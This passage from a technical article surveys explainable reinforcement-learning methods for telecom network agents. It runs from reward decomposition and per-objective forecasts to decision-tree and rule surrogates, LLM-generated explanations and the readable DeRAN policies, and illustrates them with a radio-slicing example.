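The move gives up 0.8 of broadband value to gain 2.0 of low-latency value. A manager who knows nothing about neural networks can still disagree with this trade-off, for example because the broadband customers pay more.

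With many parts, a full list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. To find it, one adds up all the disadvantages of the chosen action and then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^+ = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

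In the example, $d$ is 0.8. The low-latency gain of 2.0 exceeds this by itself, so "it shortens the low-latency queue" is a sufficient reason.

Suppose the reward has five parts, and the chosen action gains 2.0 on the low-latency queue, 0.7 on energy and 0.3 on handovers, but loses 1.5 on broadband and 0.6 on machine-type traffic. The losses total 2.1. The queue gain alone doesn't outweigh them, but the queue and energy gains together total 2.7, so the explanation can leave out handovers.

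A matching set of disadvantages, $\text{MSX}^-$, shows why the explanation had to include the energy saving. It is the smallest set of losses that would outweigh the listed advantages if the weakest advantage were removed. Without the energy saving, the advantages total 2.0. The broadband loss of 1.5 doesn't exceed that, but the two losses together do, so the explanation lists both.

In the table for 14:05, "leave the split" means leaving it for one step of 250 milliseconds, after which the policy chooses again. The table doesn't cover a customer's question about why broadband couldn't keep its 36 blocks all afternoon, because that question is about a different policy.

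The values also seem inconsistent with the 14:05 record, in which the policy was twice as likely to leave the split alone as to move the blocks. This can happen because the slicing agent draws its actions from learned probabilities and never compares Q-values when it acts. Either the value estimates are wrong or the policy learned to favor a worse action. An auditor should find out which, and not treat a high value as proof of what caused the action.

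### Values that describe the wrong future

The parts are meaningful only if they all refer to the same future behaviour. An older method, HRA, trains each part separately, as if every later action would be chosen to maximise that part alone. On the base station, HRA would calculate the broadband value as if broadband got 40 blocks from the next step onwards, and the low-latency value as if the low-latency slice also got 40. The total would therefore require at least 80 blocks in a cell that has 50.

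Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by choosing one next action for all the parts, the one with the highest total value. During training, each part moves towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s', a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward just received for part $c$ and $s'$ is the next state. They prove that, when the values fit in a table, the parts converge to the correct values for the best policy.

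They compared the methods in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. Their method learned the best route, and its values matched the exact ones almost perfectly. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its values showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it ended the episode, while the part trained on gold predicted that any other move would leave time to collect some gold as well.

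In a second test, on a simulated lunar lander, breaking the Q-value into parts revealed problems that a single value would have hidden. Designers often add "shaping" rewards, small bonuses and penalties that guide an agent's learning. Close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance. In telecom, an engineer might add a small penalty for changing the split too often, to steady the training, and that penalty might later outweigh a customer's queue in the agent's decisions.

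The researchers also found that the HRA agent had large positive values for parts of the reward that could only be negative, and traced them to the program that adjusts the neural network's weights. An operator can easily check the slicing agent for the same problem. Its low-latency term is a penalty, so a positive value for that term must be an error.

### Splitting the value by what happens next

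Rewards show which objective gained, but not which events the agent was preparing for. Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi developed a method at Hitachi that shows those events, described in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*. The user sorts possible next states into groups, such as "burst" and "no burst", and an additional neural network, called a state-wise critic, estimates the Q-value for each group. The table of bursts above has the same form as the critics' output.

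They train the critics in three steps:

1. Take a sample of the agent's stored experience, in which each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
2. Give each critic only the entries whose next state belongs to its group.
3. Adjust each critic to reduce the error

$$\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

Here $Q_k$ is the estimate of critic $k$, and $Q'$ is the original agent's estimate of everything after the next step. Using the agent's estimate for those later steps is important because a critic for bursts is trained only on bursts. If it used its own estimate instead, it would value the future as if every step brought another burst.

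The researchers tested the critics on an agent that positions power-supply vehicles before an accident. Each vehicle covers 10 MW of lost power. Accident types 1, 2 and 3 each affect one of three areas, and type 4 affects all three. The exact damage has 125,240 possible combinations of values, but four critics were enough, one for each accident type.

The trained agent put 15 vehicles in each area. Its critics gave this plan a low value for type 1 accidents, which can cause up to 200 MW of damage in area 1, where 15 vehicles cover only 150 MW. A user might therefore suggest putting 20, 15 and 10 vehicles in areas 1, 2 and 3. For that plan, the critics gave a higher value for type 1 and lower values for types 3 and 4, because area 3 would be short of vehicles. The user can see that the agent's plan does worse on type 1 accidents but better on types 3 and 4, and can object if there is a hospital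 in area 1.

The average of the four critics came within 3.5 percent of the agent's estimate for the chosen plan. This agreement doesn't show that the estimate was right. The critics matched the agent's estimates about as closely after 500 of the 1,500 training episodes, before the agent had settled on the plan it finally preferred. Such agreement is useful in an audit because an investigator may want to see exactly what the agent expected, even when it was mistaken.

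Adding the four critics made training take about five times as long. A more serious limit is that the critics sort futures by the next step alone, which is 250 milliseconds ahead for the slicing agent. A burst that arrives half a second later would fall into the "no burst" group. Tsuchiya and colleagues suggest applying the method repeatedly to look further ahead, which takes more computation, and they leave tests with real users to later work.

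### Splitting the value by time step

Ruggeri and colleagues, two of whom work at Ericsson Research, divide the Q-value by time instead. Their method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, predicts the expected outcome at each future step:

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\bigr], \qquad Q_o(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h O_h(s,a)$$

Here $h$ counts the steps after the decision, and $o$ is any outcome the user wants to follow. If $o$ is the reward, the sum is the ordinary Q-value. If $o$ is 1 when a certain event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h$ is the probability of that event at step $h$. An auditor could follow the size of the broadband buffer this way, even though the slicing agent's reward does not include it.

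For the 14:05 decision, the differences between moving the blocks and leaving them might spread over time as follows, with the discount already applied.

| Step | Broadband | Low-latency | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 |

The totals are the same as before, a loss of 0.8 and a gain of 2.0, but now they are broken down by time step. The action loses more than it gains for the first two steps and produces a net gain from the third. An operations engineer who sees the bitrate fall right after the action knows that the agent expected this, and when to start worrying if the queue hasn't shortened.

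The method learns these figures by training a separate estimate for each number of steps ahead. The expected total over ten steps equals this step's outcome plus the discounted total over the nine that follow, so each estimate builds on the next shorter one. Subtracting the nine-step total from the ten-step total gives the tenth step's contribution. The training can use data from actions the policy wouldn't normally choose, which is necessary for any comparison with an alternative.

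An explanation can cover only a limited number of future steps, $H$. When outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the steps after $H$ contribute at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude to the expected value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible value is 10, and the omitted part is at most about 3.5 after ten steps and about 0.15 after forty, which take the slicing agent ten seconds.

The experiments used a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them without running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel, including the one in ten that fails because of traffic. With 10 units, the predictions showed a likely pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and turning to the passenger only from about step 18. An observer could see from these predictions that the policy changes its plan between 9 and 10 units, which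 the two starting positions alone wouldn't reveal.

In another state, the policy chose to move south, which led to a quick pickup and delivery but had a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east carried a similar risk and also required a long detour to refuel. South had the higher estimated value, but a taxi company might well want to know that its best available plan had about a 50% chance of stranding the passenger.

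The taxi's world is small enough for the researchers to calculate the exact probabilities and compare them with the predictions. The typical error was no more than about 0.024. The worst errors, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for those it rejected. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is true on average, but an error of 0.78 can make a near-certain event look unlikely. The largest errors also affect every comparison between a chosen action and a rejected one, because they occur in the predictions for rejected actions.

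Ericsson presents the method as a way to explain why an agent accepts a worse result now for a better one later. The published tests don't yet include a network. Ruggeri and colleagues list radio optimisation as future work, along with adding confidence intervals so that users can tell when a prediction is doubtful.

### CrystalBox

The methods above work best with agents that estimate Q-values, which the slicing agent doesn't do. Patel and colleagues designed CrystalBox for agents of any type, including those that set continuous quantities such as a sending rate. CrystalBox leaves the agent unchanged and learns from examples to predict the future reward for each objective.

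The results of a network agent's actions are particularly hard to predict because they depend on traffic and channel conditions that nobody can model well. Engineers get around this during training by replaying recorded network conditions. CrystalBox runs the trained policy through the same recordings many times and records the total reward for each objective after each action. Some runs begin with an action the policy wouldn't have taken, so that the data also cover alternatives. A neural network then learns to predict these totals from the state and the action.

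Although the histories at the two streaming moments looked alike, the operator could use the predictions to answer both questions. At the first moment, the predictions showed more stalling at high quality, so medium quality had the higher total. At the second, they showed no such penalty, and high quality had the higher total because the picture was better.

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on the streaming agent and on one that controls how fast a sender transmits over the internet. They compared it with two methods that estimate the future by sampling recorded conditions. CrystalBox's predictions were closer than theirs to what happened in recordings held back from training, for every objective in both tasks and for both chosen and rejected actions. Each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for sampling.

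A CrystalBox prediction would be fast enough to fit within the slicing agent's 250 milliseconds, so it could trigger an alert before the damage occurs. In the streaming tests, alerts based on CrystalBox caught a high share of long stalls and large drops in quality, with few false alarms. The sampling methods missed every long stall. They did better on changes in quality, but with more false alarms.

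The researchers also used the predictions to adjust a reward. Their streaming agent sometimes lowered the quality when conditions looked good. When the reward gave stalling a weight of 100, predicted stalls accounted for most of these drops. At weights of 25 and 10, the agent lowered the quality less often in such conditions, and predicted stalls were less often the main cause.

CrystalBox would suit the slicing agent, whose reward already divides into three terms. But that agent has 31,752 possible actions, and the test runs could cover only a few of them in any given state. CrystalBox's predictions for rarely tried actions would be little more than guesses.

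Juozapaitis and colleagues read out the values that the agent uses to choose an action, whereas CrystalBox predicts what tends to follow an action with a separate program that the agent doesn't use. If the slicing agent learned from poor data to expect too much from a move, CrystalBox may correctly predict a disappointing result without revealing the agent's mistaken expectation.

### Linking inputs to objectives

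*BEERL* (Terra, Inam and Fersman, 2022) combines attribution scores, which connect inputs to actions, with a reward split, which connects actions to objectives. The method, Both Ends Explanations for Reinforcement Learning, scores how much each input contributes to the expected value of each part of the reward.

For the slicing agent, the low-latency advantage of 2.0 might come from the buffer reading (1.6), the slice's bitrate (0.3) and everything else (0.1), which would be reassuring. If 1.5 of it came from the machine-type packet counter instead, an engineer would suspect that the agent had learned a coincidence in the training data. Neither an ordinary attribution score nor a reward split would reveal this on its own.

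The scores are shown both before and after the reward weights are applied, which distinguishes two faults that can look the same in the agent's behavior. If the agent ignores coverage, its network may have learned nothing useful about coverage and need more training data, or the designer may have given coverage too small a weight and need to set a larger one.

*BEERL* also condenses the scores into a "focus value", which measures how closely they match the properties an engineer wants. The tests covered remote antenna tilt and two standard control exercises, the lunar lander and a pole balanced on a cart. Tilt is well suited to contrasting one action with another, since raising an antenna's beam can extend coverage but increase interference in neighbouring cells. The explanations revealed biases towards some parts of the reward, and the researchers addressed these by changing the weights.

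According to Ericsson, one of its products now uses BEERL. The company doesn't name the product or report what the explanations have achieved there.

### When the operator has a different model of the network

People often ask "why not?" because they had reasons to expect something else, and research on explainable planning starts from those reasons. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* sets out an approach called *model reconciliation*, in which a plan puzzles a person because it is the best one in the planner's model of the world but not in the person's own. The explanation should therefore tell the person how the two models differ.

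The planner has a model $M_A$, and the person has a model $M_H$. An explanation is a set of corrections $\varepsilon$, taken from the differences between the two models, that makes the plan the best one in $M_H + \varepsilon$. The shortest such set leaves out differences that have no bearing on the plan.

Suppose an engineer asks why the slicing agent didn't leave the split alone at 14:05. She thinks a burst of low-latency traffic follows such moments about 2 percent of the time. At that rate, the values in the table of bursts make leaving the split worth 6.05 and moving the blocks 5.45, so her preference is sensible. Moving is better only when the chance of a burst is above 8 percent. The useful explanation corrects only her estimate, by telling her the figure was 20 percent in the agent's training data. Another chart of input scores wouldn't have helped her, because she doesn't dispute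 that the queue was growing.

Sometimes an agent doesn't choose an action because it isn't permitted to. For example, an engineer might ask why the variant agent trained by Polese and colleagues never chose the 36/11/3 split. The designers had left that split off the agent's list of permitted actions, so the explanation doesn't require comparing expected values.

Since the slicing agent has no explicit model to compare with the engineer's, someone has to assemble an equivalent from the reward weights, the list of actions and the traffic in the training data. Finding out what the engineer believes is also difficult, and in practice it may be easiest to ask her. (Researchers have also built explanations from causal models, which describe how actions affect the system, but Tsuchiya and colleagues note that accurate ones are hard to provide for complex environments.)

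The shortest explanation can mislead if it leaves out a difference that matters later. The engineer might accept the figure of 20 percent, then learn that the bursts are much milder than the agent's values imply, and again conclude that leaving the split unchanged was right. The planning literature therefore also defines a stricter kind of explanation that no further correction from the planner's model can overturn.

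However, model reconciliation is biased toward the planner, because it corrects the person's model and leaves the planner's as it is. Auditors need to check which model is right. If the cell's logs show that bursts follow 3 percent of such moments, the engineer was right, and the agent needs retraining on traffic from that cell.

### When the estimates are wrong or the reward doesn't split

Errors in the value estimates carry over into every explanation built on them. An operator can check that the parts add up to the total and that penalties are negative, but these checks don't establish that the estimates are accurate. The HRA agent's parts added up exactly and still described a future that couldn't happen. Comparing forecasts with results over many decisions is a better test, but the logs contain results only for the actions the agent took. The operator can test forecasts for rejected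 actions only by trying some of those actions in a simulator or, with care, on the network.

A reward that isn't a sum causes a different problem. Suppose an energy-saving agent maximises bitrate per watt, and an action lowers the bitrate from 8.0 to 7.2 Mbit/s and the power from 400 to 300 watts. The ratio rises from 20 to 24 kbit/s per watt. Counting the change in power first gives a gain of 6.7 from power and a loss of 2.7 from bitrate. Counting the change in bitrate first gives a gain of 6.0 from power and a loss of 2.0 from bitrate. Both calculations are correct, so the reward has no natural division into a part for energy and a part for service.

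The operator can still split such a value by time step or by what happens next, since neither split requires the reward to be a sum of objectives. Another option is to forecast bitrate and power separately. These forecasts are easy to read, but they do not add up to the value the agent was maximising.

Researchers have also tried to learn a split of the reward automatically. A reviewer's report published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, describes a method that ties each part of the reward to a small group of inputs, with as little overlap between groups as possible. The method doesn't name the parts it finds. A part that depended on both the broadband bitrate and the low-latency buffer would match none of the operator's targets, and a manager couldn't judge whether the agent had given up too much of it.

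## Can the policy be written as rules or answers in plain words?

A forecast for each objective explains one decision, but an engineer who has to approve the slicing agent for a thousand sites needs something closer to an operating procedure. A rule such as "if the low-latency buffer exceeds 3.5 kB, take six blocks from broadband" would work, because engineers used to run networks on such rules and know how to review them. A trained neural network doesn't contain rules that anyone could copy out, so someone has to either train a rule-based surrogate to imitate it or build the agent from rules in the first place.

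### Training a tree to imitate the agent

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Engineers can train one to imitate the slicing agent as follows:

1. Run the agent in a simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the policy is most likely to take there.
3. Fit a tree. The software looks for the question that best separates states with different labels, splits the data on it, and repeats the search within each group.
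4. Let the tree control the simulated base station, and record the states that follow.
5. Label those states with the policy's actions too, add them to the data and fit a new tree.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the trees stop improving.

The relabelling matters because small mistakes take the tree into unfamiliar states. If the agent rarely lets the low-latency buffer grow beyond 5 kB, the first tree has almost no examples of longer queues. If the tree reacts one step late and the buffer reaches 8 kB, its next action is little better than a guess, and a bad guess makes the queue even longer. Relabelling supplies the missing examples, but it requires a working copy of the policy, so an operator whose vendor provides only logs can't get past step 3.

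A small tree for the slicing agent might look like this (the figures are invented, and every branch leaves the scheduling rules alone):

```
Is the low-latency buffer above 3.5 kB?
  No:  36/9/5
  Yes: Is the machine-type packet count above 40?
         No:  30/15/5
         Yes: 30/13/7
```

At 14:05 the buffer held 3.0 kB, so this tree would keep the 36/9/5 split, but the logged action was a change to 30/15/5. The tree still imitated the policy correctly, because the policy's most likely action was to keep the split and the random draw selected a less likely one. Storing the average probabilities at the end of each branch wouldn't help much, because most states with a buffer below 3.5 kB are quiet and the average for 30/15/5 would be far below the 31 percent that applied at 14:05.

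A tree also goes out of date when the vendor retrains the agent. In *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues therefore pair surrogates such as trees and rule lists with continued tracking of how closely they match the agent.

### Mistakes that cost more than others

Ordinary tree fitting counts every wrong action equally. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, adds a weight to each state in the relabelling loop:

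$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The weight is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in state $s$, so it shows how much harm a mistake there could do. In the 14:05 example, if the only two actions were moving six blocks (Q-value 5.0) and leaving the split alone (3.8), the weight would be 1.2. At four in the morning, with hardly any traffic, the values might be 2.00 and 1.98, for a weight of 0.02. The tree's training would then count the 14:05 state as heavily as 60 of these quiet ones.

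This works less well with 31,752 actions. Some of them are terrible in almost any busy state, such as leaving the low-latency slice with a single block, so the weight reflects an action that no reasonable tree would choose. The slicing agent also has no Q-values. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, suggest using the agent's probabilities instead, because a policy typically gives similar probabilities to similarly good actions. The 14:05 figures are a reason not to rely on this, because the policy gave the lower-valued action twice the probability of the other.

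Coppens and colleagues use the probabilities for another purpose, which is to shorten the list of rules. Suppose 30/15/5 and 31/14/5 are about equally good in most busy states. A standard method has to reproduce whichever of them the agent happened to prefer, and invents extra rules to separate cases that don't matter. Coppens and colleagues label each state with every action that is nearly as good as the best, and score a candidate rule by

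$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat{E}}{E}\left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of recorded states and $P$ the number in which the rule's action is acceptable. $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{P}$ are the same counts among the states the rule covers. Suppose "keep 36/9/5" is acceptable in 600 of 1,000 states. A rule that covers 200 states and is right in 180 scores $0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.06$. A rule that covers 20 states and is right in all of them scores $0.02 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.008$.

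The score favours broad rules with a few errors, which keeps the list short, but those 20 errors could all fall in states where the queue is about to overflow. A second stage therefore runs the rules in the environment and refines them based on the reward they earn rather than their accuracy on recorded data. On a benchmark based on the video game Mario, the method captured a neural network's policy in a few rules.

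### Metis and Trustee

Meng and colleagues applied this kind of imitation to networking agents in a 2020 system called Metis. It used decision trees for agents that control one device or connection, such as those that pick the quality of streamed video or schedule traffic flows in a data centre. For routing across a whole network, it used a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join any number of points and so can represent a route made up of several cables. Metis then searched the hypergraph for the connections that most influenced the routing decision. Meng and colleagues reported almost no loss of performance when trees replaced the original neural networks.

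Radio slicing is harder to express as a decision tree because each branch ends in one action, so a tree short enough to read can use only a few dozen of the slicing agent's 31,752 actions. Engineers could train a separate tree for each slice's block count and each scheduling rule, but the block counts might not add up to 50.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* directly compares Metis-style trees with its own system, DeRAN, on two tasks: dividing capacity among three slices and deciding whether a phone should switch cells. Policy size here means the number of elements in the written policy, such as the nodes of a tree or the variables and operators of a formula.

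| Policy | Slicing: median reward | Slicing: size | Handover: median reward | Handover: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 0.75 | – | 0.76 | – |
| Metis tree | 0.38 | 532 | 0.45 | 103 |
| DeRAN | 0.65 | 56 | 0.70 | 26 |

The researchers blame the tree's abrupt splits, which can't reproduce the neural network's gradual trade-offs among slices. This explanation is convincing for slicing, where the neural network sets each share on a continuous scale. It doesn't explain the handover result, because a phone can only stay or switch.

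The inputs probably matter more. The trees worked from raw measurements, while DeRAN's rules use four or five named summaries, such as the load on a cell. Without the summaries, DeRAN's average reward fell from 78 to 58 percent of the original network's in slicing and from 87 to 54 percent in handover. The researchers don't report a tree trained on the summaries, which would be the fairer test. They also describe fitting the trees directly to the original network's recorded decisions and don't mention relabelling, so the trees may have had the problem that relabelling addresses.

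Even a decision tree that performs too poorly to run a network can reveal a fault in the model it was extracted from. Trustee (Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) extracts trees from models that classify traffic for network security. The trees showed that some models had learned shortcuts, patterns that give the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, a model could appear to detect attacks perfectly because every attack in its training data came from the same machine.

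A reinforcement-learning agent can learn a shortcut in the same way. If machine-type traffic happened to drop before every burst in the simulator, the slicing agent might move blocks whenever that traffic drops. An engineer would quickly notice if the first question in the tree was about machine-type packets. But that question may be there only because the packet count varies with something else the agent uses, so the engineer should change the packet count and rerun the agent itself.

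### Answers to "when do you do that?"

People outside engineering are more likely to ask a question than to read a decision tree. Autonomous Policy Explanation (APE), the method Ericsson used to check its energy-saving agent, answers three kinds of question: "when do you do X?", "what do you do when Y?" and "why didn't you do X?" Hayes and Shah introduced it in 2017 for robot controllers.

APE begins with *predicates*, which turn each measurement into a true-or-false statement, such as "the low-latency buffer is above 2 kB". To explain when the slicing agent moves blocks to the low-latency slice, it collects every recorded state in which the agent did so and lists the combinations of predicates that occurred. Suppose there were three:

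| Low-latency buffer high | Broadband bitrate high | Machine-type packets high |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

An algorithm from the 1950s, Quine–McCluskey, then finds the shortest logical statement that covers these combinations and no others. When the buffer and the bitrate are both high, the agent moves blocks whatever the packet count, so the statement can omit the packet count for that case. When the buffer is high and the packet count is low, it can omit the bitrate. The resulting answer is that the agent moves blocks when the buffer is high and either the bitrate is high or the packet count is low. To answer a "what do you do when" question, APE works in reverse. It collects the states that match the condition and lists the actions the agent took in them. For a "why didn't you" question, APE compares the state in question with the states in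 which the agent does take that action, and reports the difference.

One of the three weaknesses Terra and colleagues identify is the amount of computation, which grows roughly as $3^n/n$, where $n$ is the number of predicates. Using one predicate for each of the slicing agent's nine measurements takes about 2,200 steps. Distinguishing low, medium and high values requires three predicates per measurement, which raises the figure to about 280 billion.

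APE also cannot explain an action that occurs in every combination of predicates, because no condition separates the states with that action from the rest. This happened in two of the three standard control exercises that Terra and colleagues tried. It would probably happen often with the slicing agent, which draws its actions at random. An action with at least a 2 percent chance in every state will eventually occur in every common combination, even if it is far more likely in some than in others.

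APE can still give the same condition for two different actions. This is accurate if the agent took both under that condition, but it doesn't help anyone predict which it will take next.

### Turning the answer back into rules

Terra and colleagues designed a replacement that always gives an answer, and tested the quality of its answers. A language model converts the user's question into a database query. The software sorts each measurement in the matching states into two to seven levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high". It then groups similar states and keeps the most common combinations of levels in each group until they cover a set share of the group, usually 70 percent. The answer mentions only the measurements that have the same level in all the remaining states. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of predicates.

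If someone asks a simulated antenna-tilt agent when it tilts upwards, the answer starts with a condition on five measurements, including interference, signal strength and the current tilt. This condition is labelled 19.31 percent. More conditions follow, each introduced by "OR".

Such percentages can mean two different things. Suppose the slicing agent moved blocks 400 times, 300 of them when the buffer was high, and the buffer was high 1,000 times in all. The buffer was high in 75 percent of the moves, but the agent moved blocks in only 30 percent of the cases with a high buffer. A reader who confuses the two figures will badly misjudge how the agent reacts to a high buffer.

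To test an answer, the software turns the answer's conditions back into rules. Each rule adds weight to its action based on how often the condition and action occurred together, and the software chooses the action with the most weight. The rules matched the agent best when the weight was based on how often the agent took the action under that condition. If a state fits no condition, the software uses the nearest one. The researchers then compared the rules' choices with the agent's in recorded states, and ran the rules in place of the agent to measure the reward.

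The telecom test simulated seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step an agent tilted its antenna up or down by one degree or left it unchanged, and earned reward for signal strength and signal quality.

| Controller | Same action as the agent | Total reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | 11.08 |
| Rules from APE | 72% | 10.54 |
| Rules from the new method, two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
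| Rules from the new method, six levels | 80% | 10.10 |

All three sets of rules kept more than 90 percent of the agent's reward, so an operator could consider running them instead of the neural network. The set that imitated the agent most closely earned the least reward. This ranking could partly be chance, because the simulations took a lot of computing and the researchers tested only a few versions. But it shows that how closely rules imitate the agent and how much reward they earn need to be tested separately.

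The control exercises showed the opposite risk, that rules can often match the agent's actions and still perform badly. Rules for balancing a pole on a cart chose the agent's action in 73 percent of recorded states, about the same as in the tilt test, but earned on average only 17 percent of the highest reward recorded for that exercise. A wrong push at the wrong moment topples the pole, whereas a one-degree tilt error can be corrected at the next step.

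With two levels, the new method generally matched the agent no better than APE. But it always gives an answer, and it can handle more levels, which improved the match. The six-level answers contained 20 or more conditions, which is more than a manager who asked a simple question will read. The researchers also found that the thresholds that separate the data best may differ from those an expert would choose. An engineer who regards a signal quality above 13 dB as high could misread an answer in which "high" starts at 10 dB.

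### Language models that write the explanation

Terra and colleagues also tried three language models to write the answers. The models left out part of the data and misdescribed some of it, so the final version fills in a fixed template and uses a language model only to interpret the question. The model can still misinterpret the question. If someone asks about evenings and the resulting query covers only the hours after 20:00, the answer will be correct but incomplete, so an auditor should see the query next to the answer.

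The language model has a larger role in the slice-admission chatbot that Ameur and colleagues built at the research institute EURECOM. For each question, a separate program splits the agent's reward into parts and saves the contribution of factors such as operating time, processing cost and bandwidth cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes the reply using these figures, an expert's description of the network and the user's question.

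The researchers measured how well the explanations tracked changes in the inputs, how consistent they were for similar cases, and how clear they were. Explanations generally scored a little better when the questions came from a prepared list than when users wrote their own. For example, the best scores for tracking changes were 94 with prepared questions and 92 with users' own questions.

They also asked technical experts to count hallucinations, statements the source data doesn't support. The experts found 15 in 200 questions from the prepared list, and 30 when users chatted freely. A company that used the chatbot for 1,000 complaints a year could expect about 75 replies with invented content even if everyone kept to the list. GPT-3.5 is several generations old and current models would probably do better, but neither this study nor Terra and colleagues' tests show by how much.

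Some of the invented answers may come from the design. The prepared list of questions includes "What would have happened if we changed a certain input?" and "How frequently does the system make errors?" A breakdown of the reward for one decision doesn't contain the answer to either. Someone would have to rerun the policy with the changed input for the first and look up test results for the second. Without that information, a language model can either report that the answer is unavailable or make up a plausible one.

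*TalkToAgent* (2025), which covers process control, takes a better approach. Its language models choose an explanation tool that suits the question, run it, and explain the result using a description of the tool and how to read its charts. To answer a what-if question about the slicing agent, such a system could call a program that changes the input and reruns the policy.

An invented reason is hard to spot because it usually sounds sensible. Given the 14:05 record, a language model might write that the agent moved six blocks "because broadband demand was falling". The record shows a steady broadband bitrate, but a shift engineer with twenty other alarms wouldn't check it. Software can catch some of these errors by checking that every number and named cause in the text also appears in the record. The operator should also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is,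 to zero, so that repeating a question is more likely to produce the same text.

Other evaluations differ on how reliable such text is. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (2025) gives a medium-sized language model attribution scores and information on how the inputs interact, and reports that specialists judged 97.5 percent of the output correct. That test didn't involve a reinforcement-learning agent. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested explanations of agents in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), and report that these often lack logical consistency and don't fit the agent's goals. Explaining an agent is probably harder because the text has to account for later consequences as well as current inputs.

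Neither Ameur and colleagues nor Terra and colleagues report how long an answer takes to generate. Lu and colleagues suggest running slow explanation methods offline in the non-real-time controller. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs belongs there. It can help with complaints and reviews, but it can't stop a bad action.

### Policies that are readable from the start

If the rules run the network themselves, nobody has to ask whether they match a hidden policy. DeRAN works this way. It learns from a neural network, but the readable version makes the live decisions. For handovers, it produced these rules, in which every score runs from 0 to 1:

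| Rule | The phone switches to the neighbouring cell if |
|---|---|
| Better signal | The neighbour's signal score is more than 0.12 higher, and its load is below 0.47 |
| Weak signal | The current cell's signal score is below 0.32 and the neighbour's is above 0.58 |
| Poor service | The service-degradation score is above 0.50, the neighbour's signal score is above 0.63, and its load is below 0.42 |

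If no rule applies, the phone stays on its current cell. An auditor can work out consequences from this table that would take many tests to find in a neural network. Whenever the weak-signal rule applies, the neighbour's signal score is at least 0.26 higher, so the better-signal rule would already have moved the phone unless the neighbour's load was 0.47 or more. The weak-signal rule therefore matters only when the neighbouring cell is fairly busy, and it has no upper limit on load. An operator may want that, since a phone with a weak signal needs another cell, but might add a limit to keep phones out of a full cell.

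For slicing, DeRAN produces a formula for each slice. The one for low-latency traffic is

$$z = 1.74\,c_1 + 1.26\,c_1^2 + 0.62\,c_1 c_2 - 0.74\,c_3$$

where $c_1$ is the stress on the low-latency slice, $c_2$ is the load on the slices and $c_3$ is channel quality. A higher $z$ means a larger share of the capacity. With $c_2$ at 0.5 and $c_3$ at 0.6, raising the stress from 0.2 to 0.8 raises $z$ from about 0.02 to 2.00. The squared term makes the response steeper as the stress grows, which an engineer can see without running anything.

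The inputs to the formula are harder to check. Each is a summary that an expert names, and the expert also chooses the measurements that may affect it, but a small neural network calculates its value. The paper lists one of the measurements used for the stress score as delay in one place and as an error rate in another. Operators can easily misunderstand even a readable formula if an input is mislabelled.

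On average, DeRAN earned 78 percent of the original network's reward in slicing and 87 percent in handover. An ordinary neural network trained on the same summaries earned 87 percent in both tasks. In slicing, reducing the measurements to four summaries therefore lowered the reward by about 13 percentage points, and writing the policy as formulas lowered it by another 9. In handover, the rules did as well as the neural network, so making the policy readable reduced the reward no further than the summaries already had.

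DeRAN was also faster. In slicing, 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 3.8 for the original network, and it used 18 MB of memory instead of 410.

DeRAN appears to protect users better than the network it learned from, but the improvement comes from the shield that corrects its actions, not from its formulas. In slicing, users missed their throughput targets 7.4 percent of the time with the original network, 3.6 percent with DeRAN and its shield, and 17.6 percent with DeRAN alone. The researchers don't report a test of the original network with the same shield, which might have done better than DeRAN.

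The shield also makes some actions harder to explain. It first applies fixed rules, for example to make the shares add up. If a small neural network then rates the action as risky, the shield replaces it with one that worked in the most similar past situation. An auditor who checks the formula would get a different action from the one in the log, so the record has to show when the shield changed an action and which past case it used.

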